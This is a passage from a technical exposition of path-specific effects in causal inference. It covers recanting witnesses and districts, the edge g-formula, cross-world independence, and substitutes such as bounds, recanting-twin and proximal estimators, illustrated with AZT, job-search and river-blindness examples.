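The path-specific effect is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 in the first model and 5/6 − 5/6 = 0 in the second. The total effect is 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6 in both, since with Z = 1, Y is 1 with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The selected path makes a difference only when R(0) = 0, R(1) = 1 and the coin lands tails. The path-specific effect is therefore half the share of cases in which R rises from 0 to 1. The experiments are compatible with any share from 0 to 1/3, and so with any effect from 0 to 1/6.

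Avin and colleagues reduce a larger graph with a recanting witness to this pattern by composing the functions along the paths, so the same obstacle applies to the larger graph.

The argument assumes that each unit is observed under only one value of Z. Shpitser notes that an experiment could measure nested counterfactuals if researchers could return a person to their original state, perhaps after a "washout period". Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention logic gates in a digital circuit as another possible exception.

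### Moving the cuts back to the treatment

The other half of the proof has to show that an effect without a recanting witness is always identified. Avin and colleagues use two rules that change which arrows are excluded without changing the effect:

1. If every arrow leaving a variable is excluded, restore those arrows and exclude the arrows entering the variable instead. The variable itself then takes its reference value, which is what it was already passing on.
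2. If every path from the treatment to the outcome through an excluded arrow already has an excluded arrow nearer the treatment, restore the later arrow. The variable at its start already has its reference value, so the second cut makes no difference.

For example, suppose we want the effect of AZT by every route except painkillers, so that only K → S is excluded. This is the only arrow leaving K, so we can exclude H → K instead. That is the only arrow leaving H, so we can exclude A → H instead. The result is the effect of AZT when each patient has the headaches they would have had without it.

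If we try the same with antibiotics, we can move the cut from B → S to P → B, but no further. The other arrow leaving pneumonia, P → S, is not excluded, so the first rule doesn't apply. The second rule doesn't apply either, because nothing between AZT and pneumonia is excluded.

Repeatedly applying the rules always reaches a point where neither applies. Suppose that some excluded arrow then starts at a variable other than the treatment, and let R be the variable furthest downstream with such an arrow. Since the second rule no longer applies, the change in treatment reaches R along a selected path. Since the first rule no longer applies, R also has an outgoing arrow that is not excluded. There are no excluded arrows downstream of R, so R passes on the change along one path to the outcome and its reference value along another, which makes it a recanting witness. If there is no recanting witness,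 every remaining excluded arrow must therefore start at the treatment.

An identified effect is therefore one that we can describe by assigning either a or a′ to each arrow leaving the treatment. In the AZT graph, there are 16 ways to select from the four paths, including selecting all or none. Three arrows leave AZT, to survival, pneumonia and headaches, so there are 8 possible assignments. These give the 8 identified selections, in each of which the two paths through pneumonia are either both selected or both excluded.

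Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call an assignment of treatment values edge consistent if it gives the same value to all paths that begin with the same arrow. They prove that, when there are no unmeasured common causes, edge consistency is necessary and sufficient for identification in a broader class of problems, including those with several treatments. Edge consistency fails, for example, when there is a recanting witness.

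### The edge g-formula

Once each arrow leaving the treatment has its value, the formula for the effect is easy to write down. We start from the earlier factorisation for models without unmeasured common causes and remove the factor for A. In each remaining factor that depends on A, we then put in the value assigned to the arrow concerned:

P(v) = Π_V P(v | the value assigned to A → V, the values of V's other direct causes)

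The product has one factor for each variable except A, and the factor for a variable that A does not affect directly contains no treatment value. Summing the product over all of these variables except the outcome gives the outcome's distribution. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the resulting formula the edge g-formula. If A affects M and Y directly and X causes both M and Y, it gives the mediation formula, in which the factor for Y contains a, the factor for M contains a′, and the factor for X contains neither.

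For the effect of AZT through painkillers, the arrow to headaches carries a and the other two arrows carry a′. The formula becomes

Σ P(s | a′, p, b, k) P(b | p) P(p | a′) P(k | h) P(h | a)

with the sum over p, b, h and k. Subtracting the probability of survival without AZT gives the path-specific effect.

The formula works because each function appears once, with a single treatment value. Potential responses of different variables depend on different background terms, so their probabilities multiply even when the treatment values conflict. For the effect through antibiotics, the function for pneumonia would have to appear twice, once with a to determine antibiotics and once with a′ to determine survival. Its two results depend on the same background term, but the product P(p | a′) P(p′ | a) would treat them as independent. The data do not determine their joint distribution.

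Robins and colleagues arrive at the same restriction by dividing a treatment into physical components. They consider a smoking-cessation trial in which nicotine and the other components of cigarettes could act separately. Suppose nicotine affects the mediator M, the other components affect the outcome Y, and smoking also affects a common cause L of M and Y. We want to predict the outcome if people received nicotine as smokers do (a) but the other components as non-smokers do (a′). If only nicotine affects L, the distribution of the outcome is

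Σ_{l,m} P(y | m, l, a′) P(m | l, a) P(l | a)

If only the other components affect L, it is

Σ_{l,m} P(y | m, l, a′) P(m | l, a) P(l | a′)

Both formulas can be computed from the trial data, but their results can differ, and the data do not show which is correct. If nicotine and the other components both affect L, neither formula is valid. The calculation would then require the distribution of L among people who receive nicotine without the other components, and the trial includes no such people.

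## Unmeasured causes and assumptions across counterfactual worlds

The edge g-formula multiplies probabilities on the assumption that different variables have independent background terms. That assumption fails when something unmeasured affects two of the variables. Only some path-specific effects are still identified in that case, and Shpitser extended the recanting witness criterion to determine which.

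### Recanting districts

A district consists of an observed variable and every other observed variable that can be reached from it through two-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes. A variable with no two-headed arrows is a district on its own. If one unmeasured factor affects M and C, and another affects C and Y, then M, C and Y form a single district, even if M and Y share no hidden cause.

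Steen and Vansteelandt explain that when there are hidden causes, districts play the role that single variables play otherwise. The joint distribution has one factor for each district, which is the distribution of the district's members in an experiment that sets all their direct causes outside the district. We can't separate the responses within a factor, so all the arrows from the treatment into a district must carry the same treatment value.

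To check whether a path-specific effect can be identified, we remove the treatment from the graph, keep the outcome and the variables that affect it, and find the districts among them. A district is recanting if a selected path and an excluded path to the outcome both start with an arrow from the treatment into that district. If both paths start with the same arrow, the variable it points to is a recanting witness. Shpitser proved that a path-specific effect can be identified from experiments exactly when there is no recanting district. With observational data, the total effect must also be identifiable.

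In the job-search trial, it matters which variables share a hidden cause:

| Hidden common cause of | Effect along workshop → re-employment → symptoms | Effect along all paths through confidence or re-employment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and re-employment | Not identified | Identified |
| Confidence and symptoms | Identified | Not identified |
| Re-employment and symptoms | Not identified | Not identified |

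For the effect in the middle column, the arrow to re-employment carries a, while the arrows to confidence and symptoms carry a′. A hidden cause of confidence and symptoms therefore does no harm, and the formula is

Σ_{l,m} P(y | a′, l, m) P(m | a, l) P(l | a′)

Shpitser uses a graph of this shape to show how an ordinary regression can misestimate a direct effect. A is a drug prevention programme, L is an intermediate outcome, M is a second programme that encourages health screening, and unmeasured conscientiousness affects both L and the final outcome Y. Among people with the same good value of L, those who did not attend the first programme are likely to be more conscientious, since something other than the programme must explain their result. A regression of Y on A, L and M compares people with the same L, so the coefficient of A mixes the direct effect of the programme with the effect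 of conscientiousness. The formula avoids this by averaging over the values of L that occur under a′.

### A hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome

The smallest recanting district consists of M and Y in the three-variable drug model. Let U be unmeasured frailty, which affects both pneumonia and survival. In a randomised trial of the drug, we can write the distribution of survival as

P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_{u,m} P(y | a, m, u) P(m | a, u) P(u)

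We don't need to know U to calculate this, because the terms on the right combine to give P(y | a). For the natural direct effect, we need

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_{u,m} P(y | a, m, u) P(m | a′, u) P(u)

Here the first two factors have different treatment values, and the trial data do not tell us how to combine them.

Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, describe how to construct pairs of models that prove this. In the smallest such pair, all the variables are 0 or 1 and U is a fair coin toss:

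- In the first model, M is 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1, and Y is 1 if an odd number of A, M and U are 1.
- In the second model, A has no effect on anything. M equals U, and Y is 1 if exactly one of M and U is 1.

| | U | M(0) | M(1) | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y(1, M(0)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
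| Second model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a trial of A, both models give a mediator M that equals 1 half the time and an outcome Y that is always 0. If researchers also set M, Y equals 1 half the time in both models. If they recorded the value M was about to take before overriding it, they would find in both models that Y is 1 exactly when the new value of M differs from the recorded one. Yet the natural direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The mediation formula gives 0 for both.

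Measuring frailty, or another variable that accounts for the relation between pneumonia and survival, would solve the problem by splitting the district. Steen and Vansteelandt describe another solution, which works even if frailty remains unmeasured. Suppose the drug causes pneumonia only by lowering the white blood cell count L, and the count affects survival only through pneumonia. The drug then has no arrow into M. The district of M and Y receives only a, the count receives a′, and the natural direct effect depends on

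P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_l P(y | a, l) P(l | a′)

Steen and Vansteelandt doubt that such variables are common. L has to mediate the drug's entire effect on pneumonia, and a hidden cause shared with pneumonia or survival would place L in the same district.

### Effects within a subgroup

A doctor may want to know a path-specific effect for patients of a certain age, or for those who had a bad reaction to treatment. Malinsky and colleagues show that such a conditional effect may not be identified even when the effect in the whole population is identified.

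Suppose that weak lungs make patients breathless before a trial and also make pneumonia more likely, while a weak heart makes patients breathless and lowers survival. The two conditions are unmeasured and independent of each other. In the whole population, pneumonia and survival have no hidden common cause, so the drug's natural direct effect is identified. Among breathless patients, however, those with strong lungs usually have weak hearts, which creates a non-causal association between pneumonia and survival. Because we are conditioning on breathlessness, it belongs in the graph, where it joins pneumonia and survival into one district. This district receives a′ through pneumonia and a through survival, so it is recanting.

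If heart trouble did not cause breathlessness, the effect among breathless patients would be identified. Breathlessness and pneumonia would still form a district, but it would receive only a′.

Malinsky and colleagues give an algorithm for any conditional path-specific effect. It first replaces conditioning on a variable with intervening on it wherever the graph shows that this makes no difference. It then applies the recanting district criterion to the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining conditioning variables, and divides this joint distribution by the distribution of those variables. The algorithm is complete, so if it fails, the conditional effect is not identified.

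The first step uses a rule from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for simplifying expressions about interventions. The rules give the conditions under which one can ignore an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or drop an intervention. The do-calculus cannot express Y(a, M(a′)), because an expression such as do(A = a) gives A the same value everywhere. Malinsky and colleagues restate the rules for potential responses and prove that their version, the potential outcomes calculus, agrees with the do-calculus on ordinary interventions.

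To apply the new rules to nested counterfactuals, they extend the graph by placing a copy of A on each arrow that leaves it. An edge intervention on A then becomes an ordinary intervention on the copies. The path-specific effect is identified in the original graph exactly when the effect of intervening on the copies is identified in the extended graph, so existing methods for ordinary interventions can check whether it is identified.

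### Why experiments can't test cross-world independence

The mediation formula requires Y(a, m) to be independent of M(a′), perhaps within groups of similar patients. This assumption is called cross-world independence because one variable is a response if the patient takes the drug and the other is a response if the same patient does not.

An experiment can test part of what the graph A → M → Y with A → Y implies. Robins and colleagues suggest comparing a trial that randomises only A with one that randomises both A and M. If survival among patients who develop pneumonia on the drug differs from survival among patients assigned to both the drug and pneumonia, then M and Y have a hidden common cause. But this comparison tests only the relation between Y(a, m) and M(a), which have the same treatment value. To test the relation between Y(a, m) and M(a′), researchers would have to observe the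 same patient with and without the drug, starting from the same state each time, which is rarely possible.

Robins and colleagues give an example in which the testable part holds and cross-world independence fails. Some people in a poor region enter a trial of ivermectin for river blindness (A = 1), and others do not (A = 0). M is whether a person takes ivermectin, and Y is poor vision nine months later. The trial assigns ivermectin at random, while people outside it can buy the drug from local shops. Ivermectin sometimes causes an immune reaction that damages the eye, and only people in the trial can use a clinic that treats it. People differ in how willing they are to accept medical care, which affects who buys ivermectin outside the trial and who gets treatment at the clinic inside it.

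Suppose that half the people are inclined to accept care, and that outside the trial they all buy ivermectin while nobody else does. Let the rates of poor vision be:

| | With ivermectin | Without ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial, inclined to accept care | 10% | 50% |
| In the trial, not inclined | 30% | 50% |
| Outside the trial, everyone | 30% | 50% |

The natural direct effect is the effect of having the clinic if people took ivermectin exactly as they would have outside the trial. People inclined to accept care would take it and have a 10% rate of poor vision. The others would not take it and would have a 50% rate, which gives 30% overall. The rate without the clinic is 40%, so the effect is −10 percentage points. The mediation formula instead uses the average rate of 20% for everyone in the trial who takes ivermectin. This gives a rate of 35% with the clinic, an effect of −5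 points.

An analyst who sees only A, M and Y cannot discover the mistake. The shared cause affects the mediator in one world and the outcome in the other, so it creates no association between them in either. Ivermectin is random inside the trial, and outside it the inclination to accept care affects who takes ivermectin but not how well they see afterwards. An experiment that randomised both A and M would therefore find the same rates as the original data (20%, 50%, 30% and 50%).

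Researchers could reveal the error with a different experiment, in which they open the clinic to people outside the trial who had already decided whether to buy ivermectin. This requires manipulating the clinic separately from the rest of the trial, which the next section discusses further.

### Independent errors and single-world models

Pearl's model is a non-parametric structural equation model with independent errors (NPSEM-IE). The "errors" are the background terms, and "non-parametric" means that the functions can take any form. This model implies cross-world independence, as shown in the derivation of the mediation formula.

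Robins's model is called the "finest fully randomised causally interpretable structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG), which Steen and Vansteelandt describe more simply as a single-world model. It assumes independence only between potential responses that can occur together under one setting of the variables. It therefore implies that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a), but not that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′). Every model with independent errors is also a single-world model for the same graph, but the river-blindness example shows that the reverse is false.

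If researchers have measured every variable in the graph and there are no two-headed arrows, the two models identify different effects:

| Effect | Single-world model | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Identified | Identified |
| Controlled direct effect | Identified | Identified |
| Natural direct and indirect effects, no recanting witness | Only within bounds | Identified |
| Other path-specific effects, no recanting witness | Not identified in general | Identified |
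| Path-specific effects with a recanting witness | Not identified | Not identified |

Whether a graph is correct can therefore depend on which model it represents. For the river-blindness data, the graph with only the arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y is correct as a single-world model, and correctly implies that the controlled direct effects are identified. The graph is wrong as a model with independent errors, because it lacks a two-headed arrow between M and Y.

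### Do these effects have empirical content?

Robins and Richardson objected in 2010 that natural and path-specific effects, as Pearl defines them, lack empirical content, and Robins and colleagues develop the argument. No intervention on A and M produces Y(a, M(a′)), so even unlimited experiments on these variables could not show that a claimed natural direct effect was wrong. On this view, a counterfactual makes sense only if it describes the result of some possible intervention. Robins and colleagues also point out that Pearl defends the practical value of natural direct effects with examples of possible interventions, such as removing a drug's side effect. These examples describe a change to the treatment, which researchers could test if they had the modified treatment.

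People who accept structural equations can reply that a nested counterfactual gets its meaning from the functions. If f_Y and f_M describe how survival and pneumonia come about, then f_Y(a, f_M(a′, U_M), U_Y) is a definite number for each patient, whether or not anyone can observe it. People also ask such questions without an experiment in mind. According to a 1996 American court opinion that Pearl cites, the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else the same.

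Some also defend the independence assumption itself by arguing that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies the single-world model but not the one with independent errors. Robins and colleagues report this argument and offer the river-blindness studies as a counterexample. A defender of structural equations can accept the example and say that the analyst drew the wrong graph, since the inclination to accept care is a common cause of M and Y. Once a two-headed arrow between M and Y is added, the recanting district criterion correctly implies that the natural direct effect is not identified. Robins and colleagues acknowledge that this graph shows the confounding accurately, but note that it hides the fact that the controlled direct effects are identified.

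The structural view gives these effects a meaning, but it does not help an analyst detect a common cause missing from the graph. Experiments provide some indirect evidence about cross-world independence. Robins and colleagues accept that this assumption should usually become more credible if randomising M reveals no confounding. But it must still rest mainly on knowledge of what produces the mediator and the outcome, including whether anything could affect the mediator under one treatment and the outcome under the other.

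### When every function is known

These difficulties don't arise if we know all the functions and can reuse the background terms. A computer simulation can meet both conditions, because it can run the same simulated patient with and without the drug. We can then compute a path-specific effect by following Pearl's definition step by step, even when there is a recanting witness or a recanting district.

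Take the effect of AZT through antibiotics, for which pneumonia is a recanting witness:

1. Draw the background terms for one patient, run the model without AZT and save the value of every variable.
2. Run the model again with AZT and the same background terms, but give every excluded arrow its saved value. Pneumonia and antibiotics now respond to AZT. The function for survival receives the new value for antibiotics and the saved values for AZT, pneumonia and painkillers.
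3. Subtract survival in the first run from survival in the second, and average over many patients.

The earlier example had two explanations for the same pneumonia rates, 20% without AZT and 50% with it. In a simulation, the program determines which explanation applies. Suppose each patient has a random number U_P between 0 and 1, and gets pneumonia without AZT if U_P is below 0.2. If patients get pneumonia with AZT when U_P is below 0.5, AZT never prevents it, and the effect through antibiotics is −0.6 percentage points. If they get it with AZT when U_P is above 0.5, AZT prevents pneumonia in everyone who would otherwise have had it, and the effect is −7 points. Using the same saved U_P in the runs with and without AZT shows which patients have pneumonia in each.

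We no longer need to assume that the background terms are independent. A hidden common cause is one more value to save and reuse, and in the earlier pair of models with a fair coin toss U, the same procedure would return an effect of 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. But the method does have requirements:

- We must be able to run each function separately and choose its inputs. A program that takes a treatment and returns only a final outcome is not enough.
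- The functions must give meaningful results for combinations that never occur in an ordinary run, such as a patient who takes antibiotics but has no pneumonia.
- Each variable must receive the same background term in both runs. Reusing a random seed does not guarantee this, because if one run draws an extra random number, every later draw may go to a different variable.
- To get an average effect, we need to draw background terms from the right distribution. To ask about a particular past case, we need the background terms of that case, and its recorded outcome may be compatible with many different values.

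Simulated environments for training agents can meet these requirements, and so can neural networks, in which every internal value comes from a known calculation. The result then describes the simulation or the network, and it holds for real patients only if the simulated functions match the real ones. Fitting a simulator to data can't guarantee this match. Both versions of the pneumonia function reproduce the results of any AZT trial perfectly, so a simulator trained on such results could contain either one.

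## Substitutes for effects that cannot be identified

When an effect is unidentified, a researcher who has trial data but no simulator with known functions can still report the range of values that fit the data, assume more about the functions, or estimate a related quantity that the data do determine. The related quantities are defined similarly to the effect they replace, but they can have the opposite sign.

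### Bounds

In the AZT example, trial data did not determine the effect through antibiotics, because they could not show how many patients AZT protects from pneumonia. Let q be the share of patients who would have pneumonia without AZT but not with it. Pneumonia rises from 20% to 50%, so AZT must cause it in a share 0.3 + q. As in the earlier calculation, survival changes by −2 percentage points among these patients and by −30 points among those AZT protects, so the effect is

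−2 × (0.3 + q) − 30 × q = −0.6 − 32q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 0.2, the effect lies between −7 and −0.6 points, so it is harmful, though the data don't determine its exact size.

Bounds are often much less informative. Robins and colleagues bound the natural direct effect without assuming cross-world independence. When M and Y are binary, the share of people with both M(a′) = m and Y(a, m) = 1 is at most the smaller of P(m | a′) and P(Y = 1 | a, m). It is at least the sum of these two probabilities minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Adding the limits for the two values of m bounds the average of Y(a, M(a′)).

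In the river-blindness example, half the people outside the trial take ivermectin, and the rates of poor vision inside the trial are 20% with ivermectin and 50% without it. The rate with the clinic could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 70%, so the clinic's effect is between −40 and +30 percentage points. The true effect was −10 percentage points. These bounds are sharp, which means the data allow no narrower range without further assumptions.

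### Assuming a form for the functions

The counterexample that Avin and colleagues built on the kite-shaped graph Z → R → V → Y with R → Y does not apply to linear models. The pairing of R(0) and R(1) mattered there because V could change Y only when R was 0. If Y is instead R + V plus noise, the effect along Z → R → V → Y is the average of R(1) − R(0), which is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 in both models. The average of a difference depends only on the two separate averages, and experiments measure both.

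A linear equation for R also solves the problem, even if R and V interact. If R = αZ + U_R, a one-unit change in Z shifts R by α in every case, so R(0) determines R(1). This is a strong assumption because it requires the treatment to affect the witness equally in everyone, or at least in everyone with the same measured characteristics. A trial can refute it by showing that the distribution of R changes shape, but cannot confirm it, because the distribution can keep its shape even when the treatment raises R in some people and lowers it in others.

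### Drawing the mediator at random

A randomised interventional effect replaces each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from the distribution of mediators under that treatment. Let G(a′) be a draw from the distribution of M(a′). Because the draw is unrelated to the person's potential outcomes,

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a′) = m)

An experiment that randomises A and M gives the first factor, and a trial of A gives the second. The formula needs no cross-world independence and works even with a recanting witness. But it assumes that setting M to a value is meaningful. An analyst without the first experiment must also have measured the common causes of M and Y.

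The question is now what would happen if a lottery decided which patients got pneumonia. In the earlier example with frail and non-frail patients, 81% of those on the drug would survive if it caused no pneumonia. If a lottery gave pneumonia to the same number of patients regardless of frailty, 82.5% would survive, because fewer of the cases would be in frail patients. Holding separate lotteries for frail and non-frail patients brings the figure back to 81%. Analysts usually use separate lotteries for each group, but they can only define the groups by characteristics that the treatment does not affect.

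This can produce a nonzero indirect effect even when no individual has one. Suppose that everyone in the job-search trial would find work after receiving the booklet. The workshop makes half the participants confident, and they also find work, but it discourages the other half, who stop looking. Work lowers symptoms by 10 points in confident people and has no effect on symptoms in the rest. The workshop's effect on employment changes nobody's symptoms, since the confident participants have jobs either way and the others would not benefit from one. But if a lottery gave workshop participants jobs at the booklet rate (100%) instead of the workshop rate (50%), average symptoms would fall by 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 points. The interventional indirect effect of the workshop through employment is therefore a 2.5-point increase in symptoms.

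### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz proposed recanting-twin effects in 2023. They keep the person's own value of the witness on one route and use another person's value on the other. Let T(a) be a random draw from the distribution of L(a) among people with the same baseline characteristics. In the job-search graph, the effects along the two routes through confidence become:

| Route | Recanting-twin effect |
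|---|---|
| A → L → Y | E[Y(a′, L(a), M(a, T(a))) − Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, T(a)))] |
| A → L → M → Y | E[Y(a′, T(a′), M(a, L(a))) − Y(a′, T(a′), M(a, L(a′)))] |

None of these four potential outcomes contains both L(a) and L(a′) for the same person, so the data identify both effects if the background terms are independent. The effects along A → Y and A → M → Y are the same as the natural ones. The total effect includes a fifth term, which is zero if any of the arrows A → L, L → M or L → Y is missing.

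A twin effect is zero whenever its route makes no difference to anyone, so a nonzero value is evidence that the route exists. But it can have the opposite sign to the natural effect. For AZT and antibiotics, the twin effect is calculated by giving patients the additional antibiotics that AZT would lead to, but taking their pneumonia status from someone else. A fifth of patients have pneumonia, so antibiotics raise survival by 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 2 = 4.4 points on average. AZT increases antibiotic use by 30 percentage points, so the twin effect is 0.3 × 4.4, or about +1.3 points, while the natural effect is between −7 and −0.6 points.

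If the witness has only two values, the signs agree when switching a route moves the outcome in the same direction for everyone, whatever values the other routes carry. That condition fails here because antibiotics help patients with pneumonia and harm those without it. If the witness has more than two values, the condition must also cover values that a person would never have, because their twin may have them.

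### When twin effects agree with natural effects

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, published in July 2026, compares the two kinds of effect. Suppose the average outcome is γ₀ + γ₁L + γ₂M + γ₃LM. Its formulas imply that the natural effect along A → L → Y minus the twin effect is

γ₃ × Cov(L(a) − L(a′), M(a))

The effects agree if confidence and re-employment do not interact (γ₃ = 0), or if the workshop changes everyone's confidence by the same amount. Otherwise, the difference depends on how L(a) and L(a′) are related within a person, which a trial doesn't measure. The paper extends the no-interaction result to log-linear models, with effects expressed as ratios. The extension is correct for ratios of geometric means but not, in general, for ratios of ordinary averages.

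The paper also simulates nonlinear models in which the effects can differ in direction between people. Each scenario has 320 combinations of parameters, and the table shows how often the two kinds of effect disagreed when the mediator was continuous:

| Witness | Outcome | Different ranking of the four routes | Different sign, A → L → Y | Different sign, A → L → M → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
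| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The first two rows are safer to rely on, because the published formulas for binary twins give impossible probabilities, such as 2 and −1, for some settings. The percentages also depend on the researchers' parameters, which they did not base on a real application. L(0) and L(1) were negatively correlated in half the settings, which made disagreement more common. People who would be confident after the workshop would probably also be relatively confident after the booklet, so disagreement may be rarer in a trial like that one. But an analyst can't check this correlation, and the size of the fifth term did not predict when the effects would disagree.

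The sum of the two natural effects through L is identified, so we can check the two twin effects by comparing their sum with it. If the sums differ by 4 points, at least one of the twin effects is off by 2 points or more. If the sums are equal, both twin effects could still be wrong by amounts that cancel. The paper also claims upper bounds on the errors for binary outcomes. The tighter bounds assume that the twin comparison makes a difference in exactly the same cases as the natural one, which need not be true when the twin's value comes from another person.

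### Sending information along a path

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) defines a path intervention that also does not require one person to have two values of the witness. Gong and Zhu separate each function from the information that arrives along its arrows. The intervention sends a chosen treatment value along one path and recomputes the variables on that path with a fresh, independent set of background terms. Every arrow off the path carries its actual value. They show that this definition covers graphs with cycles, and they claim that the effects are identified with or without a recanting witness if the background terms are independent.

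The fresh background terms make identification possible, but they also change the effect being measured. Suppose nobody takes AZT, and we send "AZT" along the path through pneumonia to antibiotics. Each patient keeps their actual pneumonia status but takes antibiotics based on a newly drawn status. This raises survival by 1.3 points compared with sending "no AZT" along the same path, the same as the twin effect. But sending "no AZT" itself lowers survival by about 5 points, even though nobody was taking AZT, because antibiotics no longer go specifically to patients with pneumonia. A comparison with the unmodified population would include this loss.

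### Splitting the treatment

Separable effects replace the question about a mediator with one about a modified treatment. In the smoking example, Robins and colleagues expand the graph by adding nicotine (N) and the other components of cigarettes (O):

A → N → M → Y and A → O → Y

In the existing data, exposure to nicotine (N) and to the other components of cigarettes (O) always matches smoking status (A). We want to know E[Y(N = a′, O = a)], the average outcome if people smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. The mediation formula gives this average if nicotine affects heart attacks (Y) only through hypertension (M), the other components do not affect hypertension, and M and Y have no hidden common cause. We don't need to assume cross-world independence, because hypertension without nicotine and heart attacks with the other components can occur in the same person at the same time. We also don't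 have to imagine an intervention that sets hypertension directly.

A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show that the prediction is wrong. Such a trial requires components that somebody can separate in practice. If an analyst defined N and O as two copies of A, the data would trivially satisfy the required independences, but no trial could set the copies to different values. One suitable component is enough, since the original treatment variable can then serve as the other.

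In the river-blindness example, the separate component is the clinic. If researchers opened it to the people outside the trial who had already bought ivermectin, 10% of them would have poor vision, compared with 20% of the people who took ivermectin in the trial. Without a hidden common cause, the two rates would be equal.

Robins and colleagues prove that, under Pearl's model, the separable and nested approaches remain closely linked unless there is a recanting witness. Suppose nicotine and the other components both affect L, a common cause of M and Y. A trial of the new cigarettes still measures their effect, but not the original path-specific effect, because each person in the trial has a single value of L, which depends on both nicotine and the other components, whereas the nested counterfactual uses two.

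### Proxies for hidden variables

Proximal methods estimate the original path-specific effect, using proxy variables to account for hidden ones. Both methods below estimate the effect along A → M → Y with the witness L held at the value it would take under one treatment. This path does not pass through L, so the effect would be identified if researchers had measured all the relevant variables. Neither method identifies the separate effects along A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y.

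Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, allow a hidden confounder U to affect A, L, M and Y. They need two proxies, Q and W. To see how these work, suppose that Y = bM + cU plus noise and that W is a noisy measurement of U. If we knew b and c, bM + cW would have the right average among people with the same U. An ordinary regression of Y on M and W would underestimate c, because W is noisy. Instead, we choose b and c so that the average of bM + cW matches the average of Y at every combination of M and Q. This works because, within a treatment group, Q is related to Y and W only through U. A function such as bM + cW is called a bridge function. The method requires that:

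- Q is related to L, M and Y only through A and U.
- W is related to A, L and M only through U.
- Q and W are related to each other only through U.
- The proxies vary enough with U. If all are categorical, a proxy needs at least as many categories as U.
- Suitable bridge functions exist, and cross-world independence holds among people with the same U and the same measured characteristics.

Bai and colleagues applied the method to 174,042 US birth records from 2016 to 2024. They estimated that adequate prenatal care reduces the risk of preterm birth by 0.06 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.07) through preeclampsia, excluding any effect through smoking. Earlier studies had found that care *increases* the risk through preeclampsia, but they included the path on which care leads women to stop smoking. The proxies were marital status and hypertension before pregnancy, which are doubtful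 stand-ins for income, housing, stress and exposure to violence all at once. Hypertension before pregnancy is also a well-known risk factor for preeclampsia, so it is hard to believe that W is related to M only through U.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* covers the case where L is hidden but has two proxies, Q and W. Given L and the treatment, Q must be unrelated to M and Y, and given L, W must be unrelated to the treatment, Q and M. Both proxies must vary enough with L. In two simulation set-ups with 1,000 people where these conditions held, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% and 91.7% of the time. When the proxies were treated as L itself, the intervals contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time.

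The same paper studies whether a college-preparatory track at school raises adult wages through test scores. The hidden witness is a set of traits such as self-discipline. Homework and absences form one group of proxies for these traits, and suspensions, fights and arrests form the other. The estimated effect is +$3.18 an hour when the traits are as they would be on the college track, but −$3.47 when they are as they would be on the general track. The paper suggests that higher test scores may lead to worse jobs for people without matching self-discipline. A violated assumption could also explain such a large reversal. For example, suspensions could directly lower test scores because students miss lessons.

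### Is an unidentified effect a bad question?

The objection that nested counterfactuals lack empirical content is especially strong for unidentified effects. To act on the effect of AZT through antibiotics, a doctor would have to withhold AZT and give antibiotics to exactly those patients who would have caught pneumonia on AZT, but nobody can tell which patients these are. On this view, a researcher who cannot identify an effect should say what change they have in mind and study its effect instead. If they can't name a change, it is unclear how they would use the original effect even if they knew it.

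But identification depends on the data and assumptions as well as the question. The effect through antibiotics cannot be identified from trial data alone, although a simulator can compute it from the same definition. It also becomes identifiable if we assume that pneumonia and antibiotics do not interact. The question is the same in each case, so failing to identify the effect does not show that the question is meaningless.

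Changing the estimand changes the question. A researcher who wants to know whether AZT harms patients by changing their use of antibiotics would get the wrong answer from the twin effect of +1.3 points. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* warns that independent draws remove the connection between different responses of the same person, which some questions are about. A court that asks whether an employer would have hired this applicant had she been a man is asking about her, not about qualifications drawn at random from other applicants.

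Substitutes are most useful when they match a decision someone could make, such as selling a new kind of cigarette or changing how many people get jobs. When the original effect is what matters, bounds at least limit its possible values, and for AZT they are enough to show that the effect is negative.

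## Estimating path-specific effects and choosing treatments by them

After identifying a path-specific effect, researchers still have to estimate it from a limited number of patients. The formula contains probabilities that nobody knows exactly, such as the chance that a frail patient on the drug gets pneumonia. Researchers can estimate the effect in several ways, each of which relies on different parts of the model being correct.

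### Three estimators

Half the patients in the earlier trial were frail. We want to estimate E[Y(a, M(a′))], the survival rate on the drug if it caused no pneumonia, which was 81%.

A plug-in estimator fits each part of the mediation formula and then calculates the result. It needs an outcome model, which predicts survival from the drug, pneumonia and frailty, and a mediator model, which predicts pneumonia from the drug and frailty. As before, leaving out frailty gives 82.6%.

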